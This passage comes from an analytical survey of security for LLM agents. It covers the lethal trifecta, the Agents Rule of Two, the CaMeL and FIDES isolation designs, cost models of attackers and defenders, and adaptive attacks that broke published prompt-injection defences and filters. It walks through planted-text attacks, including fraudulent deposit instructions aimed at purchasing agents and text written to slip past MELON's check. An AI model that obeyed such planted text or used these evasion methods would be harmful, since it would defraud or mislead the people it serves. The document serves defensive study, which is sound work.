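The security specialist Bruce Schneier made the opposing case, that the surrounding software is the weaker point, in 2020, before today's language-model agents, and republished it in 2023. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, on his site Schneier on Security, discusses well-known experiments in which researchers made a model mistake a plastic turtle for a gun, or a stop sign with stickers for a speed limit sign. An intruder who broke into the system could swap the labels "gun" and "turtle", which is much easier and would work even on a model that the turtle doesn't fool. Anyone who can copy a model by asking it thousands of careful questions could copy it more easily by breaking into the computer that stores it.

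Schneier reasons from cryptography. Researchers have broken many ciphers in theory, but attackers mostly bypass the cipher because the software, the network and the people are much weaker. He concedes that attacking a model through the system's normal interface is safer for the attacker than breaking in, and may scale better than hacking one computer at a time. These advantages have become more important since 2020, because a stranger can now reach an agent's model by sending an e-mail.

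*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, by Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), draws on experience from inside Microsoft, where the team had full access to a deployed product with millions of users. The team found that vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models, so improving each model would not have removed them. It also found that simple attacks were more likely than the mathematically crafted ones in the research literature, but just as hard to defend against.

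Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the argument into a calculation. A robust model is one that attackers cannot easily fool, but it usually makes more ordinary mistakes. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the normal model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $k$ the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. Leaving aside the cost of training, their cost equation implies that the robust model is worth having only if

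$$z<\frac{k\,p\,A}{1-p+k\,p}.$$

With $k=1$ this reduces to $z<pA$. If the normal model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the robust one must be more than 94.05 percent accurate. Training the robust model can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. But the result is very sensitive to $k$. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, even a robust model with 48 percent accuracy would be cheaper. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudulent borrower moves a loan abroad. They advise most companies against using robust models, but that advice depends heavily on $p$ being tiny, and they estimated $p$ by judgement.

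They apply this judgement to each type of attack. They consider poisoning training data unrealistic for most companies, because an attacker would have to alter a lot of data unnoticed and the owner could restore an older copy. An attacker who knows everything about a model has usually already broken in and has easier options. For example, someone who can alter a medical scan undetected could alter the patient's record instead. Attackers can recover training data through a model's answers, but adding controlled randomness to the answers limits this. That leaves evasion, in which an outsider crafts an input to get a wrong answer, as the realistic threat. They then examine eight published cases.

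| Case | Attack | Recommended remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus program | Researchers worked out which text the program associated with safe files and added it to malicious ones | A robust model, one of the few workable options |
| Face-recognition service | A badly configured web service exposed training data and code | Offline storage of the original data, simpler answers, and a robust model as a second line of defence |
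| Chinese tax office | Criminals passed a face check with stolen photos and fake video, and obtained 77 million dollars | Fingerprints, or registration in person with a cryptographic key |
| Voice log-in | Researchers played a sound that made the system accept the wrong speaker | Accept only registered devices |
| Face detection | Researchers wore a hat with a printed pattern that confused the system | Crop out the pattern, which draws attention anyway |
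| Spam filter | Researchers built a copy from data the filter left in e-mails, then used it to find messages that got through | None, since other parts of the product still worked |
| Translation service | Researchers copied one language pair by collecting answers | None, since copying every pair would take over 5,000 repetitions |
| Search engine | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results | None, since Google kept its dominance |

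Only the antivirus program and the face-recognition service needed a robust model. The tax office is the most informative case, because criminals stole real money. As often happens, the easiest way into the system was not the best place to stop the attackers. The criminals got in by fooling the face check, which counts against Schneier, but the best remedy was outside the model, which supports Raff and colleagues.

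The eight cases also provide little evidence about prompt injection, because Raff and colleagues left out attacks that people carried out without machine learning, such as Twitter users teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages. Prompt injection can be just as simple, because anyone can write a misleading sentence. Their argument that attacks take too much effort is therefore much weaker for agents. But their preference for remedies outside the model, which David C shares, still applies.

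*AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read* (RK, 2026), an opinion piece in VentureBeat, is the newer version of the opposing case and is even closer to the NCSC's position. RK writes that "the model is rarely the weak point" and blames broad permissions, missing logs and unchecked hand-overs between tools. But RK's list of workflow problems begins with prompt injection, which David C traces to the model. RK argues that these problems would remain even with a better model. David C would largely agree, at least about prompt injection, so much of this dispute is over what to call the weak point.

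### Harm from combinations

Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes an agent that has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send data out. An attacker can plant a sentence in that content that makes the agent fetch a secret and send it to them. Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such a theft. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out rather than by making the model more resistant. Those fixes don't protect customers who themselves connect tools from different vendors.

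The purchasing assistant meets all three conditions of the trifecta. Its order history contains prices and bank details, it reads e-mails and web pages written by strangers, and it can send data out in a reply or in the web addresses it requests. An attacker could plant a sentence telling it to look up a competitor's prices and include them in its reply. The wholesaler could prevent this by blocking outgoing mail and requests to unfamiliar addresses. The assistant could still pay a false invoice, which Willison's rule does not cover because no data is stolen.

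Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions. Within one session, meaning one run that starts from an empty context, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a human or some other reliable check must supervise it. A payment changes something, so the purchasing assistant breaks the rule whenever it pays an invoice without the clerk's supervision.

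The wholesaler can comply in several ways. It can have the clerk confirm every payment and outgoing message, much as Meta's hypothetical travel assistant asks for confirmation before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit. It can limit the assistant to mail from known suppliers and switch off web searches, which helps only if those suppliers are honest and nobody has taken over their mail accounts. Or it can let the assistant compare offers and write to sellers but deny it access to orders and payments. Splitting the job between two sessions would also technically comply, but saved orders could carry a supplier's text from one session into the other.

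Meta also notes that people may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule does not address wrong or misleading answers. Both limits would affect the wholesaler. For example, a seller's page could persuade the assistant to recommend a worse product without making it perform any forbidden action.

### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

Least privilege, the oldest of these designs, gives an agent only the permissions its task requires. The NCSC post repeats a version for language models from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Like Iyer and Babu's scheme, this withholds the payment tool while the assistant reads a supplier's e-mail. Without a trusted check that unlocks the tool again, the assistant can't finish a job that starts with an e-mail and ends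 with a payment.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to recover some of that lost usefulness. In the strictest, the model only translates a user's request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. This makes it immune to planted text in those results, but developers must foresee every request. A plan-then-execute agent chooses its actions before it reads anything untrusted, so planted text can change the content of a message but cannot add another message. However, the agent can't change its plan when it learns something new.

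Their product recommender suits the wholesaler's problem with sellers. A separate copy of the model reads each review in isolation and reports only on fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". Ordinary software then adds up the reports. A dishonest review can still falsely praise the product it is about, as a human could do anyway, but it cannot change what the system records about a competitor. The user loses any information in the reviews that doesn't fit a category.

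CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading and tracks where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains its parts. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, without seeing any untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the e-mails and web pages but has no tools, and it returns its answers as values in the program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

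For the purchasing assistant, a simple plan might look like this:

```
mail    = newest_mail("Harlow Ltd")
amount  = ask_quarantined("amount due", mail)
account = ask_quarantined("bank account", mail)
pay(account, amount)
```

Separation alone is not enough, because a sentence planted in the e-mail can still make the quarantined model return a fraudster's account number, even though it cannot add a fifth line to the plan. A policy close to one that Nikolaou and colleagues give would forbid any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. Under that policy, the plan above would always fail. A better plan takes the account from the wholesaler's own supplier register and the amount from the original order, but an honest supplier that has changed banks or corrected a price would have to wait for a human.

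Tags can miss influence that does not travel inside a value. Suppose the plan pays the registered account only if the quarantined model answers "yes" when asked whether the goods have been shipped. The account and the amount are both clean, but whether the payment happens still depends on the supplier's e-mail. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a formal study from 2026, confirms that such tags are not enough for every plan. CaMeL has a stricter mode that is designed to track these branches too. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found ways for secrets to leak past the tags, for example through ordinary code outside the part of the system that CaMeL tracks. They built an alternative with machine-checked proofs.

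Microsoft's FIDES is less rigid. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture counts as untrusted. Another label lists the permitted readers. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the readers of two documents, a summary of both has the readers

$$R_z=R_x\cap R_y .$$

If only the buyer and the lawyer may read a contract, and only the buyer and the clerk may read a price list, then only the buyer may receive a summary of both. FIDES normally hides untrusted text from the planning model, but the model can request it. Once the text enters the model's context, FIDES treats the whole context as untrusted and blocks risky actions.

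Costa and colleagues also define exactly which tasks a planner can complete without looking at the data. Let $S(d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the stored data are $d$. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data $D$:

$$\bigcap_{d\in D}S(d)\neq\varnothing .$$

Forwarding the newest invoice to the bookkeeper is data-independent, because the same two steps work whatever the invoice contains. Handling suppliers' requests in today's mail depends on the data, because the steps change with what the suppliers ask for. Many people want an agent for open-ended jobs like this, which isolation either prevents or leaves to a human.

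Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen pose a similar problem, because a plan written in advance must anticipate every pop-up window. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write many alternative branches beforehand, and kept at most 57 percent of the leading models' performance. Attackers could still use a fake cookie notice to send the agent down a legitimate branch to a malicious website.

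Policies like these have reduced the share of completed tasks by up to 30 percent on a standard test. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls that comparison unfair because the protected agents get no human help, while the unprotected agents in effect have human approval for everything. Many real agents ask for confirmation before risky actions, and tracking the data shows which of those confirmations are unnecessary. A human can also approve a source instead of each action, so approving an e-mail that contains ten tasks replaces ten separate approvals. This takes less of the clerk's attention, but one careless approval lets all ten tasks through.

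### What each argument predicts

Counting incidents will not settle the dispute unless people agree on how to classify them. If a planted e-mail makes an AI assistant pay a fraudster, one investigator could blame the model for acting on the e-mail and another could blame the workflow for letting it pay. It would be more useful to record how each attacker got in and which change would have stopped the attack most cheaply.

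If David C is right, attacks on newer models may succeed less often, but their success rate will rise again once attackers adapt to a defence. His view also implies that there will be breaches in which all the ordinary software worked as designed. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. David C warns of a similar wave for prompt injection. A model or filter that withstood years of attack by people who knew how it worked would be strong evidence against this view.

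Schneier's argument implies that break-ins at companies that use AI will look much like break-ins anywhere else, and that attacks on models will stay rare outside research. He expected machine-learning security to mature as cryptography did, leaving the surrounding software as the weakest point. Raff and colleagues predict instead that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the cheapest option, above all against governments, banks and firms whose models go into other companies' products. The share of incidents that start with the model should stay small or shrink if Schneier is right, and grow if Raff and colleagues are. In either case, the remedies proposed by Schneier and by Raff and colleagues suggest that changes outside the model could have prevented most of the damage.

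According to Willison and Meta, serious losses should be concentrated in agents that combine all the dangerous properties, and the same planted text should do little harm to an agent that lacks one of them. Taking away a permission should reduce losses more than switching to a better model. Large thefts from agents whose owners relied on human approval would show that approval is a weaker way to satisfy the Rule of Two than removing a property. Where companies adopt designs like CaMeL, attackers will probably stop trying to add new actions and instead try to change amounts, account numbers and which branch of a plan the agent follows.

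## Economic theory of who attacks AI systems and who pays for securing them

Which of these predictions comes true depends partly on money. Designs that limit the damage a fooled model can do already exist, but someone has to do the extra programming and accept less convenience. Attackers also have budgets, and those seeking profit won't exploit a weakness if doing so costs more than it brings in.

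### Why available defences go unused

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives an early example from cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered much more fraud than American banks, despite spending more on security. Anderson concluded that problems are likely wherever the party that could protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

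Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. The purchasing assistant creates several. The wholesaler has a reason to guard payments because it loses the money if the assistant pays a false invoice. But suppliers suffer if the assistant leaks their bank details, and the wholesaler's customers suffer if a manipulated search leads it to buy faulty parts. The model's developer can do most to make the model resist planted text, but it loses only reputation unless a contract or a court makes it pay. The clerk is in the position of the British bank customer, and may get the blame for approving a false invoice even though someone else set the payment limit and the number of approvals per day.

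*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, found a similar split. The experts considered users and nearly every sector vulnerable, but for most risks they assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments and standards bodies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the argument to deployers. In its model, each company decides how many agents to run and how closely to check them, and counts damage to others only to the extent that it is liable for it. The model therefore predicts that companies will run too many unmonitored agents. Neither work measures how companies behave.

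Vendors also have less reason to invest in security when buyers can't judge it. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth 3,000 dollars each and 100 bad ones worth 1,000. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer 2,000 dollars at first, the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price falls to 1,000. Similarly, a wholesaler comparing two AI purchasing assistants can see their prices and speed but not how often each one follows planted instructions, so a vendor can't charge much extra for the safer one. The wholesaler's customers know even less, and may not know that an AI agent chose the goods. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, add that software vendors often don't know how secure their own products are, which is at least as true of vendors of AI models.

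A published test score would help, but a vendor can train its model on a known test while attackers move on to new wording. Who pays the tester also matters. Anderson criticises Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, because vendors choose and pay their evaluators and can shop around for the easiest one. A developer that hires its own auditors may be tempted to do the same.

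Markets also reward speed. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, customers find it expensive to switch, and a popular product attracts outside programmers who make it more useful. Anderson argues that it is therefore often rational to ship early and fix the product in later versions. Strict permissions would annoy the outside programmers a new platform needs, and a model developer that wants many companies to build tools for its agents is in a similar position. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. Businesses that use AI face similar pressure. A clerk who questions every invoice looks slow, and a wholesaler that automates its purchasing early can undercut its rivals.

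How much one party's effort improves security depends on the task. Anderson and Moore illustrate this with a medieval city. If each family guards a stretch of wall, the city's safety depends on the laziest family. In single combat it depends on the best knight, and in a war of attrition it depends on everyone's combined effort. Searching a model for weaknesses depends on combined effort, while keeping a shared supplier database secret depends on the most careless company with access to it. A developer that makes a widely used model more resistant to attack is like the knight, because thousands of deployers benefit at once. But each deployer would prefer that someone else pay for that work.

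### The attacker's profit from a planted web page

Let $N$ be the number of targets an attacker reaches, $s$ the share of attempts that succeed, $V$ the money the attacker keeps from each success, $F$ the fixed cost of preparing the attack and $c$ the extra cost per target. The profit is

$$\Pi = N s V - F - N c .$$

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simpler version of this formula without a separate $c$. The attack makes money only if

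$$s > \frac{c + F/N}{V}.$$

Suppose a fraudster publishes a web page for a packaging company that doesn't exist. Planted text on the page tells purchasing agents to pay a deposit of 4,900 dollars, just under the wholesaler's limit. The page and an account to receive the money cost 300 dollars, and 2,000 agents that can make payments read the page. They come to it by themselves, so $c$ is zero. Banks reverse some of the transfers and helpers take a share, which leaves the fraudster with 980 dollars per successful payment on average. If one agent in 1,000 obeys, two of them pay, and the profit is

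$$2{,}000\cdot 0.001\cdot 980-300=1{,}660 \text{ dollars}.$$

The fraudster breaks even if 0.015 percent of attempts succeed, or about one agent in 6,500. If every agent would obey without a filter, a filter that stops 99.9 percent of attempts would still leave the fraudster with the 1,660 dollars. If the fraudster instead phoned 2,000 clerks at 20 dollars per call, the break-even rate would be about 2.1 percent, more than 130 times as high.

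The result depends heavily on how many of the agents that read the page can make payments. If only one in 50 of the 2,000 agents can, the break-even success rate among those 40 is 0.77 percent. At a success rate of one in 1,000, the fraudster would lose about 260 dollars on average. Getting the page into agents' search results may also cost far more than 300 dollars.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) does a similar calculation for false news aimed at AI trading agents. Generating a story costs less than a cent, and reaching another agent on the same news feed costs nothing. The story makes each agent place about $16,000 of orders, but someone who trades ahead of those orders earns only about $10 per agent. With 1,000 agents, the attacker would move $16 million of orders to earn $10,000. Trading ahead of the orders also requires capital and access to a broker, and the paper assumes the attacker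 has neither.

### Why many possible attacks never happen

Cheap attacks have existed for decades, but most people who neglect basic precautions come to no harm in a given year. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley attributes this to attackers' need for profit, which requires the average gain over all attempts, including failures, to exceed the average cost.

Some attacks are scalable, meaning that doubling the number of targets hardly raises the cost. In mass e-mail fraud, for example, if only one in a million of two billion internet users believes an offer from a Nigerian prince, there are still 2,000 victims. But mass attacks are conspicuous, so they attract both defenders and competing criminals, and only a few kinds of attack can run without work on each target. Attackers who have to research each victim pursue only those likely to be worth the effort, so they ignore almost everyone.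 In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley notes that fewer than 2 percent of people in the United States have above-average wealth, because a few fortunes pull up the average.

Finding the right victims is hard too. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable target and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, even after decades of medical research, mammograms come back positive only about 14 times as often for women with breast cancer as for women without it.

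Thieves must also turn access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", someone who receives the transfer and sends the money on in a form the bank can't recall. Herley argues that mules are scarcer than passwords. He cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only 2.7 million dollars.

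Some field evidence suggests that attackers economise on effort. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, argues that because turning a flaw into a working attack has a high initial cost, mass attackers should use only one flaw per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and be slow to adopt new ones. Data from two million attack signatures fitted these predictions.

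Defenders can make attacks less profitable without making them impossible. Herley suggests creating fake bank accounts to waste thieves' time. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first try, even when they knew everything about a machine-learning system, and recommend that systems stop responding after several suspicious inputs. This would raise $c$ for someone who e-mails the purchasing assistant repeatedly, but it would do little against a planted web page, which each agent may read only once.

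### How much a defender should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect one set of information. Let $v$ be the probability that an attack succeeds without extra security, and $L$ the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks at all. Spending $z$ dollars lowers the success probability to $S(z,v)$. The company chooses the $z$ that maximises

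$$[v-S(z,v)]\,L-z .$$

In one family of functions they study, $S(z,v)=v/(\alpha z+1)^{\beta}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how much protection a dollar buys. The best amount to spend, when it is worth spending anything, is

$$z^*=\frac{(v\beta\alpha L)^{1/(\beta+1)}-1}{\alpha}.$$

Their example has $L=400{,}000$ dollars, $\alpha=0.00001$ and $\beta=1$. They print 0.52 for $v$, but their results match 0.5. The company should then spend

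$$z^*=\frac{\sqrt{2}-1}{0.00001}\approx 41{,}421 \text{ dollars}.$$

Spending the optimal amount, 20.7 percent of the original expected loss, lowers an attack's chance of success from 50 to about 35 percent and the expected loss from 200,000 to 141,421 dollars. After paying for the security, the company is about 17,200 dollars better off. It accepts the remaining risk because another dollar of security would prevent less than a dollar of loss. For the two families of functions in the paper, the optimal spending never exceeds 37 percent of the original expected loss.

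*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later explanation of the model, reports proofs that this ceiling holds for many other functions, but also cases in which it fails. Gordon and Loeb assume that a company cares only about average losses, faces a single threat and already has basic security, so that even the first extra dollar buys some protection. They also assume that each further dollar buys less, and they leave out catastrophic losses and attacks that hit many sets of information at once. The company has to estimate $v$, $L$ and $\alpha$ itself. For an AI agent, $\alpha$ is especially uncertain, because a filter may work well on known attacks and poorly on new wording.

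In Gordon and Loeb's model, security spending can lower $v$ but not $L$. The wholesaler can also lower $L$, for instance by reducing the payment limit, and this may be much cheaper than making the AI model more resistant. Gordon and Loeb's other family of functions supports that idea. With the same $\alpha$ and $L$, the optimal spending is zero for information with a vulnerability above about 0.7, because protection would cost too much. If an agent follows most planted instructions, removing its permissions may make more sense than buying filters.

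The example also shows how externalities reduce security spending. Suppose a breach would cost the wholesaler's suppliers another 400,000 dollars, with the same breach probability. The wholesaler would spend 100,000 dollars on security if it had to count their losses as well as its own, but it still spends only 41,421 dollars if it can ignore them.

### What AI changes

Attackers used to choose between sending the same crude attack to millions of people and studying a few valuable victims closely. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models let them do both. In one experiment, a model read the published e-mails of 150 employees of the energy company Enron and correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a coworker, information a criminal could use for blackmail. In Herley's terms, automated research turns some targeted attacks into scalable ones. Mistakes matter little,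 since an attacker who wastes 10 percent of attempts on false leads loses only about 10 percent of the gain.

In May 2025, some of these attacks still cost too much. Searching all the Enron emails for secrets of this kind would have cost several thousand dollars. Checking 200 little-used browser extensions cost 270 dollars and turned up three serious flaws, but Carlini and colleagues thought attackers were unlikely to recover that cost at the time. Models have become more capable since then. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) treats the fixed cost of adopting AI for attacks as roughly zero.

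AI makes labour cheaper for defenders too. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. A lone attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but has only a 1 percent chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but those figures don't follow from these assumptions.) Suppose AI gives both sides 100 times as many hours. The attacker finds about 100 bugs, and the defender misses about 37 of them. With 1,000 times as many hours, the attacker finds about 1,000 and the defender probably misses none. Cheaper testing would help the attacker first and the defender later, as long as the defender repairs everything it finds. Bono doubts that defenders can keep up, because repairs must not break systems in use. The calculation also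 doesn't apply well to prompt injection, since developers can't fix misleading sentences one by one.

Bono's own model lets each side respond to the other. Let $q_0$ be the chance of a breach before anyone uses AI, and let $a$ and $d$ be the attacker's and the defender's use of it. The chance of a breach becomes

$$q=\frac{q_0\,h(a)}{q_0\,h(a)+(1-q_0)\,(1+\delta(a)\,d\,s)} .$$

Here $h$ is the extra strength that AI gives the attack, $\delta$ is how well the defender's AI still works against it, and $s$ is a scaling factor (not the success rate used earlier). In an invented example where $q_0$ is 20 percent and $\delta d s$ is 4, the chance of a breach falls to 4.8 percent if the attacker doesn't use AI. If the attacker's AI then doubles $h$ and halves $\delta$, the chance rises to 14.3 percent. The attacker gains more by weakening a larger defence, so some of the defender's spending leads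 the attacker to spend more.

When there are many companies, part of what each spends on its own protection only diverts attackers to others. A warning about a planted page helps everyone, but the company that issues it gains little. Bono therefore expects companies to spend too much on private defence and too little on shared warnings, but he argues this informally and has not derived it for a whole population of defenders.

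Agents are also more valuable targets than most of what Herley studied. A stolen e-mail password is usually worth little, but control over an agent that pays invoices has immediate value. The thief still needs an account from which the bank can't recover the money, so the shortage of money mules remains an obstacle. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) extends Gordon and Loeb's model to companies that give more capable AI more access and authority. Wider use raises both the chance of a breach and the damage from one. In Choi's formula, if a company's use of AI starts at a level equal to its security spending and then doubles while that spending stays the same, its expected loss rises by a factor of about 2.7. If possible losses are large enough, a better model can make it sensible to use less AI. This result doesn't hold if the company can use a better model without giving it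 more authority.

Shared models also create the risk that many companies suffer losses at once. Suppose 1,000 companies use purchasing agents, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious loss in any year. If the losses are independent, about ten companies suffer one each year, and more than 25 almost never do. If all the companies use the same model and a single piece of text can defeat every agent, there may be no losses in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 losses in the remaining year. The average is the same, so a company that looks only at its own expected loss won't notice the difference. An insurer would, and Anderson and Moore describe how correlated risks raise premiums. Shared models also help the attacker, who can spread the fixed cost $F$ over more targets. But one improvement by the developer can protect all 1,000 companies. In real deployments, losses are neither fully independent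 nor fully shared, because companies connect different tools and set different limits.

### Criminals and lawful manipulators

Anderson and Moore point out that companies increasingly use security technology to gain power over other users, not only to keep intruders out. For example, Anderson describes printers that detect a competitor's toner cartridge and quietly lower the print quality. The printer makers are ordinary businesses whose interests differ from their customers'.

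AI systems deal with many such parties. Sellers want purchasing agents to choose their products. Publishers want readers or payment, and may lose both if an assistant summarises their articles. Job applicants want screening software to rank their CVs highly. Some artists don't want developers to train models on their work, and can alter their images so that a model learns badly from them. A rival developer may collect a model's answers to train its own model, which is called distillation. "Lawful" here describes a party's business or purpose, so a particular act may still break a law or a contract.

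Lawful manipulators face a different profit calculation from criminals. Suppose a legitimate packaging company pays 100 dollars to reword its product page, and 2,000 purchasing agents read it. If the new wording leads one more agent in every 100 to place an order, and each order earns 40 dollars, the company makes 20 extra sales and gains 700 dollars after costs. It receives the money through the normal payment system, without needing a money mule, and can try another wording next month. Far more people are in a position to do this than to commit fraud. In theory, therefore, criminals should cause fewer but larger losses, while lawful manipulators should cause many small ones, such as slightly overpriced packaging, that a wholesaler may never notice.

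Whether such steering counts as an attack depends on what the system's owner has allowed. Listing delivery times in a format agents can easily read helps the wholesaler, while hiding an instruction to ignore all other offers is prompt injection, even if the seller delivers good packaging at a fair price. Exaggerated praise that exploits a known bias in the model is harder to classify. If text counted as an attack whenever the wholesaler would object to it after learning how it worked, a lot of ordinary advertising would count too. Counting only text that gives the agent orders would cover the hidden instruction but miss false product information, which can do just as much harm.

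Other cases depend on what each party had a right to. Artists who alter their own images may be poisoning a developer's training data in the technical sense, but they have no general duty to supply useful data to someone who copies their work. However, people who later use the model may suffer from its errors without having copied anything. A rival developer that pays for a model's answers receives only what other customers receive, though it may break the terms of service by training on them. Customers can also be manipulators, and *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tests customer-service agents against users who type instructions for profit. A customer is entitled to ask for a refund, but one who invents a company policy to get it is close to committing fraud.

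Motives hardly matter to the engineer who designs the purchasing assistant, because restricting what a page can make the agent do is effective against both fraudsters and sellers. They matter more in choosing other remedies. Banks that reverse transfers quickly make fraud less profitable but don't affect what a seller earns from honest sales. A seller with a name and regular customers has more to lose from a broken contract or removal from a search service. Publishers and artists might stop interfering if developers paid them or asked permission, which wouldn't work with thieves.

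## Laboratory attacks on models and agents

Fraudsters and pushy sellers can earn more when their attacks work more often, and researchers were measuring success rates long before there were AI agents. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues altered malicious PDF files until a classifier labeled them harmless. At about the same time, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier name the wrong object. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the model's error, shift every pixel slightly in that direction, and repeat. Malware is harder to alter because the program still has to run, but attackers can add bytes that it never executes. In 2018, Kolosnjaji and colleagues changed less than 1 percent of a file's bytes and usually fooled a neural network that reads raw program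 files.

Most of the defences that followed failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at top conferences. The main exception is a form of adversarial training in which the developer generates new attacks against the model throughout training and teaches it to resist them. This gives only partial protection, and only against the kind of change used in training. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported that their best image classifier was right on about 94 percent of small, unaltered test pictures, but on only about 74 percent under a standard set of attacks that shifted each pixel by at most 3 percent of its range.

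### Adaptive attacks on published defences

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tried such attacks on 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the users themselves try to get a forbidden output. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

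The team considered attackers with three levels of access: the full weights, the scores that a model gives to possible next words, or only the finished output. It allowed them a large amount of computation because it wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computation that would take. In the search method, a language model proposed eight new versions of the planted text, another model graded from 1 to 10 how close each came to the goal, and the program fed the better attempts back for improvement. In the reinforcement-learning method, the attacking model got five tries per session and 32 sessions per test case, and its weights changed according to what worked. The team also gave that attacker the part of the original paper that explains the defence.

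| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off text with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on sample injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model filters the text | Above 90% |
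| PIGuard | A separate model filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Many of these tests used AgentDojo, a public test bed in which agents do everyday jobs such as handling e-mail, workplace chat and travel bookings. Against AgentDojo's fixed list of attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1 percent of attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2 percent. Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker. MELON's second run, for example, only asks the agent to summarise what it has read, so an attacker who knows this can write text that tells the agent not to carry out the attack when it is summarising.

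The team also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents in 40 challenges. Together they beat all 40, while the automatic search succeeded 69 percent of the time on a selected subset.

A defense that has been broken can still make attacks harder. When contestants attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1 percent of their submissions worked without MELON and 0.4 percent with it, so the attacker needed nearly 28 times as many tries. With a version of GPT-5, MELON made no clear difference (1.9 percent without, 2.4 percent with). Contest rates are noisy, however. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter on (23.8 percent) than with it off (9.3 percent). A filter has no obvious way of helping an attacker, so this probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned.

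Filters also have to let harmless text through. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office messages, such as a note that company policy requires deleting a temporary file, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate email. Developers sometimes accept this trade-off. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and says that its filters for dangerous requests still block some harmless ones out of caution.

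In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 papers on prompt-injection attacks, 14 of which used automatic optimisation. But they found that defences and benchmarks still rely mainly on handwritten templates.

### Public competitions

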